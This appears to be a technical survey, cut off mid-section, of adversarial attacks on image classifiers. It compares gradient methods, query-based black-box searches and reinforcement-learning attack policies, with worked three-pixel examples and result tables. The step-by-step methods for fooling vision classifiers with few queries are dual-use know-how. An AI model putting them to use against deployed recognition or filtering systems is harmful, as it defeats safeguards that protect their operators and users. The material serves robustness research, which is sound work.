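# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers as sequential decision problems, and the effect of partial observability

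## Adversarial images and decision processes

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier output the wrong label. Security researchers build such attacks to find out how easily classifiers can be fooled and to train ones that are harder to fool. Most attacks solve an optimisation problem over the pixels from scratch for each image. Less commonly, researchers train a program to alter images step by step, so that experience on one image helps with the next. The attack then becomes a series of decisions, and the program may lack information it needs to make them well, for instance because it receives a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels.

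### Images, perturbations and budgets

An image is a list of numbers, so if every colour value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image with $d$ values is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has $d = 268{,}203$. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes $x$ and returns a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The victim classifier is the one the attacker wants to cause to make an error, and its parameters stay fixed throughout the attack. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and the classifier receives $x+\delta$, whose values must also lie between 0 and 1.

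Two norms measure the size of a perturbation in most of this work:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. An attack's budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation its rules allow, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. For example, adding 0.01 to every value of that 299 by 299 image gives a perturbation of 0.01 in L-infinity and about 5.2 in L2.

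An attacker can want either of two things, which Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, write as

$$\max_\delta\; L(f(x+\delta), y) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \ne y$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in $y$ falls. The first line asks for the greatest loss within a budget, the second for the smallest change that causes an error. In both, any wrong label will do. A targeted attack demands one particular wrong label.

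Researchers usually report an attack success rate. They take the images that the victim labelled correctly before the attack and measure the share that it mislabels afterwards, with the perturbation inside the budget. They exclude images that the victim already mislabelled, since these would inflate the rate.

Tiny changes to pixel values can be enough to make a classifier err because there are so many of them. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction favors a wrong answer, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m d$, which grows with the number of values even though the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that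 told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the error rate rose to 99%. Deep networks aren't linear, but they hypothesized that these networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and supported the hypothesis by showing that attacks derived from it worked on deep networks too.

### What the attacker has access to

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) sets out the standard division of attacks by how much the attacker can see of the victim classifier. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit images, each counting as one query, and read the outputs. A black-box attack is score-based if the outputs include class scores and decision-based if they include only the label.

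In practice, an attacker learns much more from a score than from a label, because a score shows whether a failed attempt was a step in the right direction, while a label usually shows only that it failed. *AutoAttacker*, by Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, gives examples of both kinds of service, a commercial nudity filter that returned a probability and a malware detector that returns true or false.

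Queries cost money and attract attention, so black-box attackers try to use few. Guo, Gardner and colleagues calculated in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that some existing attacks could cost up to $150 per image at the prices Google then charged for image recognition.

### Following the gradient

White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. A direct gradient method follows it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step that spends the whole L-infinity budget:

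$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

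The projection $\Pi$ moves any image that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity that just means clipping each value. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its own length. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing the loss; it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

A three-pixel image is enough to see this work. Take a classifier that computes the margin

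$$g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.8$$

and outputs "cat" when $g$ is zero or more and "dog" otherwise, with the probability of cat equal to $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The image $(0.5, 0.4, 0.8)$ is a cat. Its margin is 0.2, so the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. With the loss equal to minus the logarithm of that probability, the gradient is about $(-0.90, 0.45, -0.23)$ and its signs are $(-1, +1, -1)$. One FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ produces $(0.4, 0.5, 0.7)$. The margin drops to $-0.15$, and the label flips to "dog".

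PGD with $\alpha = 0.04$ takes more steps. After one step the image is $(0.46, 0.44, 0.76)$ with a margin of 0.06, and the classifier still labels it a cat. After two steps the margin is $-0.08$ and the attack has succeeded. A third step would take the first pixel to 0.38, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back at 0.40 and PGD ends at the same image as FGSM. This always happens when the classifier is linear, because the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network the signs change as the image changes, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

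The same example illustrates the smallest-change goal. Each unit of L-infinity budget can lower the margin by $2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5$, so any budget above $0.2/3.5 \approx 0.057$ is enough to make the margin negative.

### Searching without a gradient

A score-based attacker can approximate the gradient by changing each value in the image slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. On the three-pixel image, this takes four queries, one for the original and one per pixel. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) points out that a single gradient estimate would take 268,204 queries on Inception v3, a widely used network that accepts 299 by 299 images.

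Four methods that use fewer resources are common baselines. SimBA, from Guo and colleagues, picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, tries adding it and then subtracting it, and keeps the first change that lowers the probability of the correct class. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square of pixels at each step and keeps the change if the loss improves. The Bandits attack, from Ilyas and colleagues, maintains a running estimate of the gradient, corrects it with a couple of queries per step and carries it over to the next step, where the true gradient is usually similar. HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, needs only labels. It starts from an image that the victim already mislabels and moves to the boundary between right and wrong labels. It then estimates the boundary's orientation from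 the labels of random points nearby, takes a step, and repeats the process, getting closer to the original image.

All four methods run a separate search for each image and keep nothing from earlier images, although Bandits carries information from step to step within an image. They do not all have the same goal. Square Attack looks for an error within a fixed budget, while HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that produces an error, so comparing them fairly requires choosing a budget first.

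### An attack as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" because, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward do not depend on the earlier history.

Domico and colleagues train their attacks in a process of this kind, and a simplified version of it fits the three-pixel cat. The state holds the original image, the current image, the correct label and the victim's scores. An action changes one pixel by at most 0.05. (Theirs changes five values at a time, out of 3,072.) The environment, meaning everything outside the decision-maker, clips the result to the budget of 0.1 and sends it to the victim as one query. If the probability of the correct label has fallen, the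 change stays; otherwise the image goes back to what it was. The reward is the fall in the logarithm of that probability. An episode is one attack on one image, and it ends when the victim errs or the steps run out. One episode might go like this:

| Step | Action | Margin afterwards | Probability of "cat" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower pixel 1 by 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.046 |
| 2 | Lower pixel 1 by 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.049 |
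| 3 | Raise pixel 2 by 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.488 | 0.025 |

The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this episode has a return of 0.111. Swapping the second and third actions doesn't change the final image or the undiscounted total of 0.120, but it lowers the return to 0.108 because the bigger gain comes later.

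A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an attack policy is a learned policy that chooses the next change to the image. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. If the policy always plays the three moves in the table, the value of the starting state is 0.111 and the value after the first move is 0.072. The starting value is the first move's reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $0.046 + 0.9 \times 0.072 \approx 0.111$. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies from rewards, relies heavily on this recursion. It also uses a variant of the value function, the Q-value, which is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards.

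Three reinforcement-learning algorithms matter for attacks on classifiers. Deep Q-networks (DQN) train a network to predict the Q-value of every available action under the best policy and pick the action with the highest value, which suits problems with few actions. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making the actions that beat expectations more likely, with a cap that removes the incentive to change the policy too much at once. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy to balance earning reward against keeping its choices random, and learns from both stored and new experience.

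### When the policy cannot see the whole state

So far the policy has received the full state, but a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not assume this. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) defines a POMDP as an MDP with two additions: a set of possible observations, and an observation function $O(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. The policy must choose its action based on $o$.

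Suppose the attack policy receives only the average brightness of the current image. After two moves the image might be $(0.4, 0.4, 0.8)$, with pixel 1 already at the limit of its budget, or $(0.5, 0.4, 0.7)$, with pixel 3 at its limit. Both average 0.533. In the first case the best next move is to raise pixel 2, which flips the label at once. In the second case the best move is to lower pixel 1, which the projection would cancel in the first case. Two states that have different best actions therefore produce the same observation, which is called aliasing. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, has to treat them alike.

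A policy with memory can do better by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given all the observations and actions up to now. After taking action $a$ and observing $o'$, it updates the belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Say the belief is split evenly between the two images and the policy lowers pixel 1 by 0.05. If the average stays at 0.533, the projection must have cancelled the move and the first image was the true one; if the average falls to 0.517, it was the second. The belief goes from one half to certainty, possibly at the price of a wasted query. A policy that remembered its own two earlier moves wouldn't have needed the test.

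Average brightness is too poor an observation to build an attack on. A realistic observation is a latent representation, the vector that an encoder network produces from an image. This vector is usually much smaller than the image and may leave out information that the attack needs.

### Sequential attackers and sequential victims

A search for "reinforcement learning" and "adversarial attack" mostly returns work on a different problem, in which the victim is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. Schott and colleagues survey that literature. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) is a good example, but it can be confusing because it uses both an MDP and a POMDP.

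One test case is an agent that plays the video game Pong. At every step, the attacker sees the true state of the game and shows the agent a slightly falsified version. The agent acts on the false version, and the real game advances according to that action. Choosing the falsifications well is an MDP because the attacker sees the full state, while the agent faces a POMDP because it no longer does.

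With an image classifier, the roles are reversed. The victim has no memory and does not plan, so it gives the same image the same scores however the attacker produced it. Only the attacker acts in sequence, its changes accumulate in the image, and any partial observability is the attacker's. Results about attacks on sequential agents therefore don't necessarily apply to attacks on classifiers, even when both are described in the same terms. For example, Russo and Proutiere found that agents with recurrent networks, which have a form of memory, were more robust to attack. This is evidence that memory helps a victim whose inputs are falsified, but it doesn't show whether memory would help an attacker with an incomplete view of an image.

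## The case for treating an attack as optimisation

The victim's scores depend only on the image it receives, so whether an attack succeeds depends only on its final image. This suggests that attacking one image is a search for a single good point, and that describing the search as a series of decisions adds terms but does not change the problem. Mądry and colleagues take this view. They train classifiers against the worst perturbation within the budget and describe finding it as "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network".

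The argument depends on the victim staying fixed. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of game-playing agents that learn to beat other agents, argues that this is realistic because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing one player turns a two-player game into an MDP for the other. With an image classifier the problem may be simpler still, because there is no game position for the attacker to change. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe their attack as a game, but they also assume that the victim neither retrains nor adds countermeasures between queries.

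### Why the path drops out

Write $p_y(x)$ for the probability that the victim gives the correct label, and let $\Phi(x) = -\log p_y(x)$, which is the loss from the three-pixel example. Suppose the reward for each step is the fall in the log-probability of the correct label:

$$r_t = \log p_y(x_t) - \log p_y(x_{t+1}) = \Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

Adding up the rewards of an attack with $T$ steps, without a discount, gives

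$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

Each intermediate image enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. The attacker can't change $\Phi(x_0)$, which belongs to the original image, so the best possible return is

$$\max_\pi \sum_t r_t = \max_{x \in R_T(x_0)} \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)$$

where $R_T(x_0)$ is the set of images that $T$ permitted steps can reach. The right-hand side contains no policy. (A policy that chooses at random only averages over reachable images, so it can't beat the best of them.) If the steps can reach every image within the budget, this is exactly the problem of finding the greatest loss within the budget.

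In the three-pixel cat example, the intermediate probabilities cancel when the three rewards are added without discounting. Their total, 0.120, is the logarithm of 0.550/0.488, the ratio of the first probability of "cat" to the last. If the episode continued after the label flipped, six moves could take all three pixels to their limits and produce the FGSM image, for a total reward of 0.173.

*Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations* (2016) describes optimisation algorithms in general in terms of rewards, where the reward for each new sample is the improvement it brings and the cumulative reward is the total improvement.

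### PGD as a fixed policy

Since the two problems have the same solution, a method for one is a method for the other. Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, observe that running any optimisation algorithm amounts to running a fixed policy in an MDP. The state holds the current point and the gradients so far, and the action is the next step. For PGD with an L-infinity budget, the policy is

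$$\pi(x_t) = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \Phi(x_t)\big)$$

and the environment adds the step to the image and projects the result back into the budget. Nobody trains this policy. Its designer writes down the rule and picks $\alpha$.

PGD is also a greedy policy. For a small step $a$, the reward is approximately $\nabla_x\Phi(x_t)\cdot a$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\alpha$, this is at most $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the sign step reaches that maximum. If we ignore the projection, PGD therefore maximises the immediate reward to first order and takes no account of later rewards. On the cat image with $\alpha = 0.04$, the approximation gives a first reward of 0.063, and the true value is 0.065.

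A greedy policy can get stuck at an image that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. If that happened often, planning ahead might help a lot. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended at different images, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is probably the best empirical support for the optimisation view, since it suggests that the route matters little even when the attacker doesn't plan ahead. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated images with much higher loss may exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

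A learned policy can do better than a hand-written one. Li and Malik trained a policy on small logistic regression problems, and on new problems of the same kind it beat gradient descent and two other standard algorithms at almost every iteration. Its advantage was large in the early iterations, so much of the gain was in speed. L-BFGS, an older method that uses estimates of curvature, still reached slightly better final values.

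### What a gradient costs

PGD takes little computation with white-box access because of backpropagation. A network computes its scores layer by layer, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through those layers, reusing the derivatives of each layer for everything that feeds into it. In the three-pixel classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-0.45$. The attacker computes this once and multiplies it by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 to get all three partial derivatives. In the same way, one backward pass computes all 268,203 partial derivatives for a 299 by 299 colour image, with an amount of computation comparable to that of classifying the image.

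A black-box attacker has to measure these derivatives from outside. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, use the two-sided difference

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $F$ is the attacker's objective, $e_i$ is a step in the $i$-th value alone, and $h$ is 0.0001. The error shrinks with $h^2$, whereas the error of the one-sided version shrinks only with $h$. But each partial derivative takes two queries, so one gradient takes 536,406. Chen, Zhang and colleagues put a single evaluation of Inception v3 at tens of milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds, one PGD step would take three hours and forty steps would take five days.

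The ZOO attack avoids most of the queries needed to estimate a whole gradient. It estimates the derivatives of 128 values at a time, which takes 256 queries, and updates only those values. For large images, it first searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit, then moves to finer perturbations if progress stalls. Even so, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite an average of 2,118,222 queries for ZOO's targeted attacks on MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels.

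### Improving without a gradient

An attacker can improve an adversarial image without knowing the whole gradient. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) points out that gradient estimation and random search both rely on the same measurement, $F(x + \mu u) - F(x)$, where $F$ is the function the attacker wants to reduce, $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the step size. For small $\mu$, this is about $\mu\,\nabla F \cdot u$. A gradient estimator multiplies the measurement by $u$ to build up an estimate of the gradient. Random search uses only the sign of the measurement, keeping the change if it is negative.

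About half of all small random changes help, because reversing a harmful direction gives a helpful one. Each attempt takes one query, because the attacker already knows $F(x)$. But a random direction in $d$ dimensions is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a small helpful step typically gains only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as a gradient step of the same length. For a 299 by 299 colour image, that is about 1/518.

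Square Attack, a random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gets around this by making large changes that classifiers are sensitive to. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel at plus or minus $\epsilon$, because they found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are particularly sensitive to such patterns. It then proposes squares, also at plus or minus $\epsilon$, which shrink on a fixed schedule. Almost every pixel value therefore stays at the edge of its budget.

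Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search on a smooth objective without a budget approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. The gradient's expected size falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. The proof covers a variant of Square Attack because the original L-infinity proposals don't directly meet one of its assumptions. Neither version needs a value function or a plan.

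### RIBA: a decision process reduced to one step

In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) start from the sequential formulation and end up close to the static one. Their attack, RIBA, begins with an MDP whose state is the image and whose action is an entire perturbation. Each new perturbation is applied to the original image, so the state never changes. They therefore cut every episode to one step. They also remove the state from soft actor-critic's actor, which proposes actions, and its critic, which predicts how good those actions are.

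An action is a vector $a$ with one number for each value in the perturbation, and it produces the image

$$x_a = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \epsilon \tanh(a),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every action respects the L-infinity budget automatically. The reward is

$$R(a) = \max_{k \ne y} \log p_k(x_a) - \log p_y(x_a)$$

where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$. This is positive exactly when some wrong label beats the correct one. The telescoping reward used only the probability of the correct label, which can fall a long way without the label changing. Subtracting the value of $R$ for the original image would turn the reward into an improvement, but that value is constant, so it makes no difference to which perturbation is best.

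The attack on each image then runs as follows:

1. RIBA tries five random perturbations and stores each with its reward in a replay buffer, a memory of past attempts.
2. The actor draws a new perturbation $a = \mu + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard random noise. For CIFAR-10, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are lists of 3,072 numbers each, and they make up the entire actor.
3. RIBA spends one query on the result and stops if the victim errs. Otherwise it stores the perturbation and its reward.
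4. The critic $Q$, a network with a single hidden layer of six units, takes 40 training steps on samples from the buffer to reduce $(Q(a) - r)^2$.
5. The actor takes 120 training steps to reduce $\tau \log \pi(a) - Q(a)$, and the process returns to step 2.

In the last formula, $\pi(a)$ is the probability density of drawing $a$. The term containing it keeps the proposals varied, and RIBA adjusts the weight $\tau$ automatically. The other term moves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ towards perturbations that the critic rates highly. None of the 160 training steps queries the victim.

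The critic is in effect a small model of how the victim responds to changes in one image. It is differentiable, so the actor can follow its gradient when the victim's own gradient is unavailable. RIBA discards the actor and critic when it moves to the next image, which makes it a per-image search that uses reinforcement-learning components. It learns sequentially, but its proposals don't build on each other, so it can send several at once. With batches of eight, it needed 24 rounds of queries on average instead of 107, although that means 192 queries in total.

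Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack on three classifiers: a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and an Inception v3 and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The first two are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

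| Victim | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |

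RIBA wins most clearly on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that victim and ran each of the other attacks with its suggested settings. The ImageNet results are mixed. On Inception v3, Square Attack needs fewer than half as many queries as RIBA on a typical image, but RIBA does better on the hardest 5% of images, with a median of 1,484 queries against 2,442. On ViT-B/16, by contrast, RIBA has the lower median but the higher mean, so it must need a great many queries on a minority of difficult images. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's stripes are less effective on transformers, which would explain the medians but not RIBA's higher mean. The query figures exclude failed attacks.

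The choice of reward mattered more than any other setting tested. On 200 CIFAR-10 images with three random seeds, taking logarithms of the probabilities cut the mean number of queries from 579 to 107. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose loss inspired this reward, had already explained that logarithms help because a well-trained classifier is often nearly certain, so a useful change barely moves the raw probabilities. If the correct class drops from 0.9999 to 0.9998 and the runner-up rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the gap between them changes by 0.0002, but the gap between their logarithms changes by 0.69.

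Cutting the actor updates per query from 120 to 20 raised the mean only to 120. The amount of randomness mattered more. Soft actor-critic's usual target for randomness, which scales with the number of values in the action, raised the mean to 306.

RIBA shows that a black-box attack can be competitive without a changing state. In a separate test on a robust classifier, it also matched PGD's success rate. It doesn't show that state is useless in attacks that accumulate changes. Each RIBA agent attacks only one image, so that image would have been a constant input.

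### What the telescoping argument leaves out

The derivation proves that the return depends only on the last image, but it doesn't establish how hard that image is to reach. An attacker allowed three moves on the cat image has to pick the right three, whatever image six moves would reach. That choice is easy against a linear classifier, where the attacker should always make the moves with the largest weights first. In a deep network, the value of one change depends on the others, so a policy may have to make a move that looks poor to set up a good one later.

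Acceptance rules can forbid moves that temporarily raise the probability of the correct label. Suppose two changes each raise that probability on their own but lower it sharply together. An attack that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the pair. The telescoping equation still holds, but only because the set $R_T(x_0)$ now excludes the better image, and determining which images belong to that set requires considering the paths the attack can take.

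Discounting brings the intermediate images back into the return. With a discount $\gamma$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t = \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(x_t)$$

and the last term vanishes only at $\gamma = 1$. This can change which final image is best. Say one route gains 0.5 immediately and then nothing, while another gains nothing and then 0.6. The second ends at the better image, and a policy with $\gamma = 0.9$ prefers it, since $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the delayed gain is worth only 0.48, so the policy prefers the first.

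Penalising each query has a similar effect. With a penalty of 0.03 per query, the net return on the cat image is 0.035 after two moves and 0.030 after all three. A policy that can choose when to stop would stop after two, one move before the label flips, unless its designer added a bonus for success.

Some rewards don't telescope even without a discount or an added penalty, so every intermediate image affects the total. Li and Malik penalise the value of the objective at every step, so that their policy learns to lower it quickly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues considered rewarding the change in the target class's score, but found that a reward based on the score itself worked better. They nonetheless judged their task to have much less sequential complexity than ordinary control problems, which supports the optimisation view even though they treated the attack as a sequential decision problem.

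*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines most of these complications. It receives only labels and starts from an image that the victim already mislabels. It then restores as many altered values as it can to their originals, undoing any restoration that loses the wrong label. The policy picks one of seven rules for grouping the altered values and ordering the tests, rather than choosing pixels directly, and each pick uses up to 32 queries. The main part of the reward is roughly the share of attempted restorations that succeeded, and the discount factor is 0.8. The state summarises the search so far, including how many values remain altered, how many queries are left and how well each rule has worked recently.

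In targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,000 queries each, the learned policy left a median of 24.5 altered values. Without the state it left 44.5, so a state that changes during the attack can be useful to a learned policy. However, always using one particular rule left 25.5, and the difference from the full policy was not statistically significant. That rule uses history, because it records which values it has failed to restore, but it needed no training, so a good hand-written policy was enough here, as it was with PGD.

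The derivation also treats each image as a separate problem. Domico and colleagues refer to this limitation when they call earlier attacks "stateless optimization".

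## The case for treating an attack as a sequence of decisions

A learned policy is useful mainly to an attacker who targets more than one image, because per-image searches such as SimBA and Square Attack start each image without anything that earlier queries revealed about the victim classifier. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues made this argument for AutoAttacker in 2019, objecting that even Bandits loses what it has learned once the attack on an image succeeds. They wanted a policy that takes the image as input, so that it can produce a different perturbation for each image while its parameters retain what it learned from the others. Domico and colleagues make the same argument with the example of an attacker who repeatedly tries to evade a facial recognition system that limits queries.

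Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also gave two reasons for using reinforcement learning that don't depend on having many images. First, a real system may return only a label, which has no useful derivative, and an attack may succeed only after many steps. Reinforcement learning needs no derivative from the victim model and can cope with delayed rewards. Second, they argued that an attack that only follows the gradient can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, whereas reinforcement learning also explores.

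These two reasons favour reinforcement learning over gradient methods but not over search methods. Square Attack searches at random without derivatives, and HopSkipJump needs only labels. Sparse feedback is also a problem for reinforcement learning. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents DBAR, a label-only attack trained with rewards, and reports that it struggles to achieve its first success if its initial perturbations are too small. The main argument for learning a policy is therefore that it can reuse experience.

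However, a policy could reuse experience without making a sequence of decisions, by producing a whole perturbation at once. Whether the steps matter depends on how researchers define the state, the actions and the reward, and these definitions vary widely.

### AutoAttacker

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe their attack as a game in which the agent moves around the set of images within the budget, with the victim's output as its only feedback. They distinguish three levels of detail in that output:

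- In the logit setting, the victim returns a score or probability for every class.
- In the partial-information setting, it returns only some of the classes, like a sentiment-analysis service that lists the sentiments it detects. The attacker's target class may be missing from the list at first, so the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer.
- In the binary setting, it returns a yes or no for each class.

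They proposed DQN for problems with discrete actions and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for continuous ones. Their experiments used only DDPG, against a victim that returned class scores, so they didn't test their claim that the approach keeps working when the output is less detailed.

DQN can't compare every available action when an action consists of 784 real numbers. Like RIBA, DDPG instead trains an actor to output actions that get high values from a critic, but DDPG's actor and critic both take the state as input and keep their parameters from image to image.

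A step of the attack on an MNIST digit goes like this:

1. The actor receives 300 numbers, which consist of features that a convolution extracts from the image, the target class and the victim's output. With ten digits, the last two take up 20 numbers and leave 280 for the image.
2. The actor outputs 784 numbers, one for each pixel, and the algorithm adds exploration noise. In a targeted attack, the noise points from the original image towards a random example of the target class and shrinks as the episode goes on.
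3. The algorithm applies the result to the image and queries the victim.
4. It stores the experience in a replay buffer and trains both networks on a batch drawn from that buffer, which can include experience from earlier images.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried several rewards and settled on

$$R = w_1F_T(x') + w_4\max\Big(0,\; F_T(x') - \max_{k\ne T}F_k(x')\Big) + \frac{c}{w_5\|a\|_2}$$

where $F_k(x')$ is the victim's score for class $k$ on the new image, $T$ is the target class, $a$ is the action, and $c$ and the $w$'s are positive constants. The first term rewards a high score for the target, the second rewards its lead over the other classes, and the third favours small actions. As written, the third term grows without limit as the action shrinks to zero. This may be connected to a problem they reported, that the estimated Q-values could grow out of control when they combined a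 high discount factor with the term for action size.

The victim model was a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. The goal of a targeted attack was to make the network classify each digit as the next one, for example a 1 as a 2. An episode ended when the attack succeeded or after 100 steps.

| Goal | L-infinity size | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.3 | 6% | 19 |
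| Targeted | 0.4 | 44% | 11 |
| Untargeted | 0.4 | 73.4% | 55 |

For comparison, the AutoAttacker paper cites a 100% success rate and an average of 996 queries for GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, on targeted attacks at 0.3. AutoAttacker's very low query counts cover only successful attacks, so they mostly describe easy images.

These results give little evidence of whether the agent's experience on one image helped it attack the next. The agent trained while it attacked, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did not report how its success rate changed over time or compare it with an agent that was reset after each image. They called the results preliminary and explained one way training can fail. If the actor proposes actions that are too similar, the critic can't learn to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and its gradient then doesn't push the actor towards different actions. They also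 pointed out that actions in standard control problems rarely consist of more than 20 numbers, far fewer than the 784 in this attack.

### Changing five values at a time

Domico and colleagues use much smaller actions. Their state is

$$s_t = \big(x_t,\; y,\; f(x_t)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current image, $y$ the correct label and $f(x_t)$ the victim's output. An action names five of the 3,072 values in the image and a change for each:

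$$a_t = \{(i_1,\delta_1),\dots,(i_5,\delta_5)\}, \qquad |\delta_j| \le 0.05$$

These limits were chosen after preliminary experiments with one to ten values per action. The policy network uses the image-recognition network EfficientNet to extract features and a smaller network to turn them into a probability distribution over actions. PPO trains both networks.

They define two processes, one for each of the attacker's goals. The process for finding the greatest loss within a budget, RL Max Loss, first produces a candidate image:

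$$\tilde{x}_t = x_0 + \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + a_t - x_0\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks any perturbation whose L2 norm exceeds $\epsilon$ until it fits. The environment queries the victim on the candidate and keeps it only if the probability of the correct label has fallen:

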